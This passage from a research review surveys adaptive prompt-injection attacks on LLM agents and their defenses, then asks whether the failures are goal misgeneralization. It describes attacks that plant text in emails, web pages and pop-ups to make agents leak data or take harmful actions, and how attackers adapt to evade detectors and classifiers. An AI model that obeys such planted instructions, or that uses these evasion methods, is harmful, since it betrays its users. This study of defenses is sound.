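Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, covering ten models and five defenses. Participants wrote a text to plant, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. They weren't told which defense, if any, was in place, but they defeated every challenge.

At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because it sets several hundred of them against a single run of the program. Three people tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

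The success rate per submission could still be very low, such as 0.2% to 0.3% in the sandwiching challenge on GPT-5 Mini. Some rates were higher with a defense than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% worked with it. A detector that only blocks text can't make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who attempted each challenge and how hard they tried.

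For similar reasons, the researchers warn against using their numbers to rank defenses. They chose the attack method to suit each defense, and the benchmarks and goals also differ. Each high attack success rate is evidence that a particular defense can fail, but a 20-point gap between two defenses may be due more to differences in the attacks than in the defenses.

### Attackers with full access to small agents

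Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had obtained similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with weaker models and a more powerful attacker, who had the weights of the agent and any detector. They tested eight defenses on an agent built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, an early open model, and six of the eight on an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The 100 test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the planted text contains instructions to take a harmful action or steal the user's data.

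For one of the eight defenses, the researchers fine-tuned each agent on examples of itself resisting an injection, which lowered the attack success rate on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%. They then used gradient-based searches to fit a string of tokens to each test case, which took about half an hour on one GPU. These adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defense on both agents.

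Their most instructive result concerns a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Gradient search often produces gibberish, and the filter caught 65% of the strings from a search that did not account for it. When the researchers made their search favor more natural text, the filter caught 1%. Both attacks were powerful, so a tester who had run only the first would have had some reason to conclude that the filter worked.

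The attack results were weaker on AgentDojo. In 16 cases with the Llama agent, the adaptive attack succeeded in nine with no defense, seven with a warning in the prompt and five with a language model as detector. Zhan and colleagues suspect that AgentDojo's much longer inputs make it harder to find effective adversarial strings. Their strings also influenced only the agent's first action, so attacks that needed two steps succeeded less often. They did not test combinations of defenses or measure how each defense affected ordinary use.

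A web page owner who can't see a model's weights could not compute strings like these. The search attack on Meta SecAlign is more worrying in practice because it needed only the agent's visible behavior and a few dozen tries, and it produced ordinary sentences. The two kinds of failure may also have different causes, since a string fitted token by token to a model's weights resembles an adversarial image, while a plausible sentence is the kind of input a model gets in normal use.

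### Does the attacker learn, or just repeat?

The first results from the multi-round tests by Jain and colleagues did not show how much of the attackers' progress over 15 rounds came from learning and how much from repetition. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. A later revision puts the success rates within 15 rounds slightly lower, at 7.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each figure is the share of 315 contests with at least one success.

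For the revised paper, the researchers ran a direct test on three scenarios. They gave every attacking model 15 attempts, but let only half of the models see their earlier attempts and the defending model's replies. Those with the history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. In two of the 13, the defending model approved code that the attacker had repaired, so 11 may be the fairer count. In these scenarios, at least, the attackers succeeded because they could learn from the replies.

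Memory can also help the defending model. In a separate test, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defending model started afresh each round, and in 17 of 54 when it could see the previous rounds. A web page owner who tests a text in one session after another faces a model that starts afresh each time.

The average rates don't show how much the models differed, or that their ranking reversed between two scenarios. Jain and colleagues repeated both scenarios with 60 contests per defending model. In the first, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. Attackers obtained the password in 30 contests against Claude, six against GPT-5.4 and three against Gemini. In the second, an assistant decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker, writing as the paper's author, can invent instructions from someone in authority.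 Attackers succeeded in 26 contests against Gemini, one against GPT-5.4 and none against Claude.

Changing the prompt had similarly uneven effects. The researchers added a paragraph telling the model to trust the earlier, main part of its input when a later addition contradicts it. Across six scenarios, this reduced successful attacks from 110 of 270 to 70. On the two scenarios involving invented authority, successes fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to zero, while on the password scenario they stayed at 18. So defensive wording can stop an attacker who adapts, at least within 15 rounds and for one kind of attack. But the added rule is based on the order of the text, which is only a rough guide to who wrote it.

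Most of the successful attacks were specific to one model. When the researchers replayed 62 successful sequences, 67% of trials succeeded against the model they had originally worked on and 12% against the other two. Attacks transferred from GPT-5.4 to Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but from Gemini to GPT-5.4 in only six of 114.

These rates are not directly comparable with AgentDojo's rates above 90%. The attackers had 15 tries instead of 800, and the success curve was still rising at the fifteenth. Only 11 of the 21 scenarios are indirect injections, and the models had no tools, so a program judged success from what they wrote. A broader rule for what counts as a leak raises total successes from 108 to 152 out of 945. The software around the model also affects success rates. In a companion competition, 20 teams and the organizers each built defensive software around the same open model, OpenAI's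 gpt-oss-20b, and success rates ranged from about 6% to 32%.

### Web agents that read the screen

Some agents operate a browser by looking at screenshots, so attackers can target them through what appears on the screen. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested defenses for such agents with pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Six kinds of pop-up looked like everyday notices, such as a request to sign in or to prove that the user is human. Each led to one of three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing on a fake sign-in page, or granting permission on a page the attacker controls. None of the malicious addresses appeared on the screen.

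The researchers used one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent receives only the screenshot, and a browser-use agent also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attacker was a language model that had information about how each defense worked but no access to its weights. It had up to ten tries per page to adjust the pop-up's wording and some background settings. The researchers then ran each resulting page three more times and calculated the share of runs that reached the harmful outcome.

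On average, adapted pages succeeded in about 92% of runs against both kinds of agent. That figure overstates what adaptation achieved, because the fixed pages already succeeded in about 90% of runs with no defense, and most defenses barely lowered that. Adaptation made a large difference in only four of the 21 combinations of defense and agent:

| Defense | Agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
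| SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | Browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | Computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | Computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD (worked examples in the prompt) | Computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages largely because they happened to look plain. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, rather than from recognizing injections. Visual complexity was a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right answer on this one set of pages but was not what the defense was supposed to detect.

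The trained detector WARD's score depended heavily on the choice of fixed test. Its developers had hardened it against adaptive attacks on text. On an older benchmark, whose pop-ups state the malicious request openly, the larger version of WARD cut successful attacks to zero for both the browser-use agent and the computer-use agent. On the new fixed pages, which have ordinary-looking notices and were not adapted to WARD, attacks succeeded in 87.0% of runs with the browser-use agent and 91.5% with the computer-use agent.

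Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their own attack pages, and successful attacks fell to zero again. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups with the browser-use agent and 38.9% with the computer-use agent, up from 1.1% on both. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The zero also comes from a fixed set of attack pages, so it doesn't show how well the detector would catch new adaptations.

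Pages that had worked against Qwen also succeeded in more than 80% of runs against two other models under every defense. These attacks appear to transfer much better than those in the tests by Jain and colleagues, but the two models were also highly vulnerable to the same pages with no defense. The main tests used only one 8-billion-parameter model, which limits what they show about larger agents. Also, an agent that sees only a screenshot of a normal sign-in notice cannot tell from the screen where the button leads, and a careful person might click it too.

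### Failures with and without training

Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out one family of defenses. In systems such as CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before reading any outside text, so in most of the chosen cases planted text could not have changed which tools it called, but such systems suit a narrower range of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places CaMeL in a wider group that enforces security outside the model, through fixed rules on what the agent may do. Several of these systems reportedly stop nearly all attacks on AgentDojo. As with detectors, such results are little evidence of what the model itself has learned.

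Where security does depend on a model's judgment, the gap between fixed and adaptive results appears with and without a trained defense. In one AgentDojo test, GPT-5 Mini had no added defense, only whatever training OpenAI had already given it. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. The gap also appears with spotlighting and sandwiching, which change no weights, and with PIGuard, which was trained on labeled examples to sort text into two classes, not to follow a user's instructions. Because the gap appears in systems trained on something else, or not trained against injections at all, SecAlign's preference objective can't be the whole explanation.

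Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded by adjusting familiar kinds of attack until one worked. They noticed no strategy in its attacks completely new to the research literature or the internet.

These failures may not all have the same cause. A detector that looks at a planted sentence on its own may miss it because the sentence is harmless in most contexts. An agent built on Meta SecAlign has more information, including the user's request and a label marking the sentence as outside data, yet it still carried out the attacker's instruction in 96% of cases. Any explanation of the trained defenses has to account for the agent's failure and be consistent with the detector's.

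## Adaptive tests of deployed models

Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked defenses that researchers had published. Companies that sell language models also attack their own products, and a few publish the results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind runs adaptive attacks on successive versions of Gemini, and how much training Gemini on those attacks helped.

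### Google's attacks on Gemini

In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarize their latest email, which the attacker wrote. Earlier in the conversation, the user mentioned a passport number. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls its email tool and sends that number to the attacker's address. The attacker knows neither the number nor the rest of the conversation, so the email has to work in many different conversations. The researchers wrote 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario, let the attacker practice on some of them, and measured how often its best email worked on 500 it had not seen. A 70% success rate means the same email worked in 70% of those 500 conversations. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search program could instead write a new text for every case.

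Three attack programs produced the main results. Actor-Critic and Beam Search both use the probabilities Gemini assigns to its possible outputs, Actor-Critic to improve ordinary sentences and Beam Search to find strings of random tokens. TAP also writes ordinary sentences but uses only Gemini's outputs. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defense, at least one of the three succeeded in more than 70% of conversations in every scenario, and TAP came close to 100% in nearly all of them. Producing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

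The team then tested eight defenses that don't change the model's weights, four that changed the prompt and four that tried to detect attacks. The researchers first replayed texts developed against the undefended model, then reran the attack programs with each defense in place to produce adapted texts. Three of the four prompt defenses barely helped even against the replayed texts. In 16 of the 24 pairings of a defense with an attack program, the adapted texts did at least as well as the replayed ones. In the other eight they did worse, even though the attacker had more information. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses made the search's feedback less useful while leaving Gemini just as vulnerable, much as some image defenses had made the gradient less useful to attackers. Testers therefore need to try both replayed and adapted attacks.

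The defense that held up well was a warning, placed after the retrieved text, telling Gemini not to reveal the user's private information. Adaptive TAP attacks succeeded against it only 10.8% of the time. But the warning would also stop Gemini from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wanted it to. Shi and colleagues add that the warning is probably unusually well suited to their tests, because the attacker needs only one extra tool call.

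### What training on attacks gained

For Gemini 2.5, the team trained the model itself. The attack programs generated thousands of successful injections in varied conversations. The team then gave the model the same conversations with the warning added, and kept the responses in which it ignored the injection and did the user's task. Fine-tuning on those responses taught Gemini to do the same without the warning. The team also used reinforcement learning. They included the email tool in the training data but left out the calendar tool, to see whether the training would carry over to it.

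A fixed test suggested that it had. The researchers collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 and involving five tools that were absent from the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The team then ran the attack programs afresh against the new model:

| Scenario | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
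|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from about 89% to 42%, a real improvement. The improvement was largest against random tokens and smallest against TAP's ordinary sentences in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed test alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness.

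The table compares two generations of a model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. The test used the same attack programs that had produced the training data, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues later used their own search program to attack Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model of the same generation, and the attack succeeded in every AgentDojo case.

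In the calendar scenario, adding the warning cut TAP's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2% against the trained Gemini 2.5 and from 100% to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0. The warning lowered the rate by almost 90 percentage points on both models. With or without it, the rate was about five points lower on Gemini 2.5 than on Gemini 2.0. Gemini 2.5 had trained on responses it would give when warned, but in this scenario it still needed the warning to give them. The warning may also have worked for a reason unrelated to roles, because a model can obey a rule against revealing private information without working out who wrote the text asking for it.

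### A stronger attacker on the same forty scenarios

Anthropic has published more recent figures in its system cards, the testing reports it releases with new models. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 1, 2026, gives results for two versions of Shade, an attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, on the same 40 coding scenarios. Shade combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers, and makes 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan trained both versions on those 40 scenarios. It trained the first against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. It trained the second for longer and on more varied attacks.

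The table shows results without Anthropic's added safeguards against prompt injection. "Thinking" means that the model reasons in private before it acts.

| Model | First Shade: attempts | First Shade: scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
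| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% | 29 of 40 | 84.94% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% | 4 of 40 | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |

The attack success rate for Opus 5 with thinking rose from under 3% to over 90%, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. Sonnet 5 remained the most robust, but its rate with thinking rose about 65-fold. The stronger attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 about twice as often when thinking was off, whereas the first attacker's results had misleadingly suggested that the model was slightly safer that way.

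Anthropic considers this test highly permissive. A real attacker usually can't practice on the target's exact tasks, and making hundreds of attempts risks detection. An attacker trained on the test scenarios may also have learned tricks that work nowhere else, so 90.93% is not an estimate of how often Opus 5 would fail in ordinary use. But the first version of Shade trained on the same scenarios, so this advantage can't by itself explain the difference between the two versions' results. Attacks can also reach high success rates without it. CAISI's red-teamers reached 81% on AgentDojo tasks they had held back, and Google's programs succeeded on conversations that weren't used to train them.

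Anthropic doesn't name the models that the stronger version of Shade was developed against. If they were closer to Opus 5 than the models used for the first version, that similarity may explain part of the increase. Even so, Anthropic will use the stronger version as its main coding test from now on.

### Which model answered

These rates are for a product that can contain more than one model. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for signs of hacking and sends the requests it flags to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The coding attacks triggered the classifier very often. In the first Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, 99% of those sent to Fable 5 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. Sonnet 5 answered all the requests sent to it.

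In the coding tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only when Opus 4.8 handled the request. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in the first test and 2,826 in the second, and no attack succeeded on any of them. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests in the second test. The stronger attacker's overall success rate was 56.87%, which implies that it succeeded in roughly 89% of the attempts that Opus 4.8 handled.

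Fable 5.1 may well be much more robust than Opus 4.8, but the classifier determined which attacks reached it. The flagged requests looked most like hacking and may have included the most effective attacks. The results for Opus 5 suggest that this selection matters. Only 2.68% of all attempts in that test succeeded, so at most about 5% of the attempts that Opus 4.8 handled can have succeeded, compared with 9.77% when Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5.1. Running both models on the same attacks with the classifier off would show whether Fable 5.1 is more robust, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep the classifier on.

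The fallback also makes the increase for Opus 5 harder to interpret. Some attacks in the second test succeeded against Opus 5 itself, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the successes came through the older model. The comparison is cleanest for Sonnet 5, which had no fallback in the first test. Its attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%.

### Two hundred successes in 27 scenarios

The first Shade test also shows why a per-attempt rate is hard to interpret by itself. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with thinking, or 8,000 in all, and 2.68% of 8,000 is about 214 successes. If every attempt had independently had a 2.68% chance, the probability that a given scenario would survive all 200 attempts would be

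$$(1 - 0.0268)^{200} \approx 0.0044$$

and the expected number of surviving scenarios would be 40 × 0.0044, or about 0.17. Shade should have broken all 40 scenarios, or just possibly 39. It broke 27.

So the successes were concentrated in 27 scenarios, averaging about eight in each, or 4% of attempts. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. The successes may have been even more concentrated, because the published totals don't show how they were distributed among the 27. Shade could have succeeded about eight times in each, or 188 times in one and once in each of the other 26. In that last case, someone whose work resembled the one scenario would face far more risk than the 2.68% average suggests.

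The stronger Shade broke all 13 scenarios that the first Shade had left unbroken, so Opus 5 was not safe in them. Even without that result, 200 failed attempts would not have shown that a scenario was safe, because one with a small chance of failure per attempt can survive that many by luck. The concentration of failures in the other scenarios depended on the attacker as well as the model, and much of it reflected what the first Shade hadn't yet learned to do.

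Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, showed a similar pattern on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a success rate of 4.7% for a single attack, 33.6% for ten attempts, and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

### Added safeguards and other settings

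Anthropic's products also use filters, called prompt-injection probes, that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. Against the stronger Shade, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5 with thinking, and from 56.87% to 12.80% for Fable 5.1. They made much less difference to the number of scenarios broken. Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 against Fable 5.1. The probes would seriously hinder an attacker with one attempt, but an equally prepared attacker with 200 attempts would usually get through.

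The probes lowered Sonnet 5's rate with thinking only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but perhaps the few attacks that succeed against Sonnet 5 are also the ones that look least like injections.

Success rates were far lower when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Across 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5 with thinking (0.18%). These rates are too low to show which of the two models is safer. Against Opus 5 without thinking, the success rate was 3.57%. Computer use may be harder to attack, but the stronger version of Shade was built for coding, and Sonnet 5 had also looked nearly immune in the coding scenarios until it was tested against that version.

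For browser agents, Anthropic tested newer models with attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7, making ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. With the safeguards off, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and 21 of the 29 came through fallback models. With the probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions turned on, none succeeded. Nobody adapted these attacks to the newer models or to the safeguards, so this result doesn't measure resistance to adaptive attacks.

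### The same models on a fixed benchmark

Gray Swan also maintains a fixed benchmark, which it developed with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. It consists of attacks that people submitted in public competitions, and Gray Swan favors those that worked against several models. Anthropic reported the lowest attack success rate yet for Mythos 5, and then a lower one for Opus 5.

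Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 on July 24. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted the next day. The 90.93% result came out less than six weeks later.

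By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had also grown, with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks bringing the total to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate within 15 attempts rose to 4.8% for Opus 5, more than double the July figure, and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Fable 5. The September tests also included fallbacks for the first time, but Anthropic found that these made no difference to robustness on this benchmark, so the new scenarios and attacks are the likelier cause of the increase.

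Fable 5.1 set another record on the new version, at 1.0%. In the benchmark runs that went to a fallback model, usually Opus 4.8, only one of 1,653 attacks succeeded. The stronger Shade, however, succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 89% of the time.

The two tests also differ on where Fable 5.1 is weakest. On the fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of computer-use cases and 0.3% of coding cases. Shade's attacks succeeded far more often in coding than in computer use. A developer deciding where to add protection would choose differently depending on which results they read.

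The benchmark does show differences between models, however. The best competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the recent competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. An attacker who copies known injections would succeed much less often against Claude than against most competitors, but the gap could be quite different for an attacker who develops new injections for each model.

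### What other developers publish

Few other companies publish comparable figures. VentureBeat compared what three developers had disclosed about Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Anthropic gave success rates for each setting, which ranged from 0% to 78.6%, and showed how they rose as the number of attempts increased from one to 200. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores, and Google gave only improvements over its earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that two of its test sets for GPT-5.2 came from the same data as the model's training examples, so high scores on them don't show how the model would handle new attacks. Anthropic's 90.93% stands out partly because Anthropic published it, and models from companies that haven't published such a figure may be no safer.

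None of these companies claims that training will eliminate prompt injection. Shi and colleagues describe an academic consensus, based mainly on research into adversarial images, that better training alone can't fully solve the problem. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also said that formally separating commands from data, which is the remedy for injection attacks on databases, can't eliminate it. Anthropic once reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described even that as a meaningful risk.

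These judgments rest on experience and analogy, and nobody has proved that a trained model must always be vulnerable. They also concern the model more than the system around it. Google's team wants to combine training with controls outside the model, such as CaMeL.

### What a falling rate shows

A newer model may resist an old attacker better for several reasons, and the old attacker's results alone can't show which apply. Training may have removed many of the weaknesses any attacker could use. It may instead have taught the model to resist the kind of text this attacker writes, leaving other weaknesses in place. Or the developer may have changed something around the model, such as a classifier that sends suspicious requests elsewhere.

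Testers can check whether a newer model has fewer weaknesses by running a new attacker on both it and the older model. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come close to this test. On the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 appeared less than half as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. Against the stronger Shade attacker, the attack success rate was an estimated 89% for Opus 4.8 and a measured 90.93% for Opus 5. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers only requests that the classifier had flagged, and the Opus 5 figure may include some fallback responses. Still, Opus 5 should have had a visibly lower rate than Opus 4.8 against Shade if the July improvement had come from removing most of the weaknesses in coding tasks, and it did not.

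Some of what a model gains against old attacks can still carry over to new ones. Sonnet 5 had the lowest coding rates against the first Shade and, with thinking on, by far the lowest against the second. Gemini 2.5 also kept part of its improvement when Google's programs ran new attacks against it. But neither the size of the gain nor a rate near zero shows how much will carry over.

Resistance to old attacks still helps against people who copy them. It is harder to learn how a model will do against someone who studies it, because the developer has to keep improving its attackers and run each new one on its older models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes. But the rates for Opus 5 with thinking ranged from 0.18% to 90.93% depending on the setting and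 the attacker, so "similar or better" could describe very different levels of security. Anthropic has since released another pair of models, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September figures already describe an earlier generation.

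## Four explanations of the failures and what each predicts

An agent that emails its user's passport number to a stranger may have learned to follow whatever instructions it reads, or it may have learned to serve its user and mistaken the stranger's text for the user's. The attack success rate is the same either way. AI safety researchers call competent pursuit of the wrong goal "goal misgeneralization" and an inability to achieve the right goal a "capability failure". Which term fits a successful prompt injection depends on how the terms are defined and on what the model learned.

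### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. Its behavior fit the goal of moving right, which had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

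Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any system that learns, including language models. Their account has four conditions:

1. The feedback in training was correct. If training rewarded the wrong behavior, researchers call the failure specification gaming instead.
2. In the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. A model is capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training it from scratch. Changing the prompt counts as tuning, and so does fine-tuning on a little data.
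3. Without that tuning, the model's behavior in the new setting does not fit the intended goal.
4. Its behavior there does fit some other goal, which also fitted its behavior in training. Behavior fits a goal if it performs the corresponding task well.

Shah and colleagues do not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want to pursue it. Saying that the CoinRun agent has the goal of moving right only summarizes what it does.

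If the second condition fails, the model has a capability failure. Shah and colleagues show both types of failure in an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it because following was always the right thing to do. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them.

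Langosco and colleagues have a different test, which asks whether the agent's behavior looks goal-directed at all. Let τ be a record of what the agent did. They compare

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \quad\text{with}\quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The left-hand sum is the probability of that record if the agent was pursuing one of a set of possible goals *R*, each with a prior weight η. The right-hand sum is the probability of the same record if the agent was a "device" following some fixed rule *d*. An agent that scores badly has misgeneralized its goal if the left-hand sum is larger on average. This test worked in a small grid world where every square was a possible goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger settings, and there is no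 agreed list of possible goals for an email assistant.

Even CoinRun is less clear-cut than it seems. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. When the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, so the agent may have failed partly because it couldn't perceive the coin. Whether that makes it a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition depends on how quickly someone could tune the agent to go for the coin.

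Nobody appears to have applied the term "goal misgeneralization" to prompt injection. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) comes close, discussing injection alongside "optimization against the wrong objective", but it attributes injection to the system's inability to maintain a stable hierarchy of authority.

### Four things the model may have learned

A trained model that passes a fixed test and then fails against an adaptive attacker could have learned any of four things.

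One explanation, attack recognition, is that the model may have learned to recognize known attacks. It would then ignore planted text only if that text resembles the attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues call this attack memorization. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual tests can't rule it out. Attacks appear only in the less trusted role, both in training and in testing, so a model can get a high score by spotting attack-like text without checking which role the text is in. Attack recognition predicts that a simple attack will succeed if it looks unfamiliar to the model.

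The model may have learned to obey the right source but to identify sources by cues anyone can copy, such as style. This is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe. This explanation predicts that attacks will succeed more often the more closely they imitate the user or another trusted source, such as the model's own reasoning.

Alternatively, the model may have learned to follow instructions that stand out, regardless of who wrote them. In ordinary instruction training, the instruction that stands out is nearly always the user's, so a model that follows it also serves the user. This explanation is harder to apply to a trained defense, because a model that followed every instruction would fail on training items that contain injections. If it is correct, the defense training must have added exceptions to the older habit or taught the model to prefer whichever instruction stands out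 most. This explanation predicts that planted instructions will work better when they are emphasized or prominently placed, even when the model can tell that they came from a web page.

The last explanation is limited robustness. The model may have learned to serve the user and to ignore planted instructions in nearly any wording that people would normally write, but a determined attacker can still find rare inputs that make it fail. If so, finding these inputs should take many attempts, and small changes to a successful text should often stop it from working.

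### Which of these are goal misgeneralization?

The clearest case is a model that follows salient instructions no matter who wrote them. Like the agent that followed the wrong bot, it skillfully does something that used to coincide with the intended task. To count as a case, the model must also be capable of ignoring the injections, and some evidence suggests that models often are. For example, a warning in the prompt stopped most of one program's calendar attacks on Gemini 2.5, and changing a prompt counts as tuning.

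In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity when it had just read an injection. Their software then began the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injections. On difficult AgentDojo settings, the attack success rate fell from 34.6% to 0% for a 27-billion-parameter model and from 47.2% to 2.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. This suggests the models could ignore these injections when prompted to, but it doesn't show that they could ignore every injection an attacker might find.

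Attack recognition probably counts as goal misgeneralization as well. Shah and colleagues include image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. They describe its misgeneralized goal as detecting rulers. By the same reasoning, a model that ignores only familiar attacks has the goal of following any instruction that doesn't resemble those attacks. But if every shortcut counts as a wrong goal, calling a failure goal misgeneralization adds little to saying that the model learned a shortcut.

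Under the definition, a failure caused by forgeable cues is goal misgeneralization if quick tuning could get the model to rely on role labels, and a capability failure if it couldn't. Behavior alone doesn't settle which it is. We could say that the model has the goal of serving the user but is bad at recognizing them, or that its goal is to serve whoever sounds like the user. Both descriptions fit the same behavior, and the definition doesn't depend on what is inside the model.

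Limited robustness is hard to classify as a capability failure or a goal failure. It sounds like a capability failure, since the model learned the intended goal and can't always achieve it. However, Shah and colleagues contrast goal misgeneralization with cases where a model breaks or acts randomly, and an agent that falls for an injection does neither. It calls the right tool and enters the attacker's address correctly, so its behavior on that page fits the attacker's goal very well. Across all the pages it reads, including those with failed attacks, its behavior fits serving the user much better. The definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't specify whether the "new setting" is the one page or all of them. Langosco and colleagues warn that goal and capability failures are hard to separate in models that learn from labeled examples, and they mention adversarial examples as an open case.

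### The forged letter

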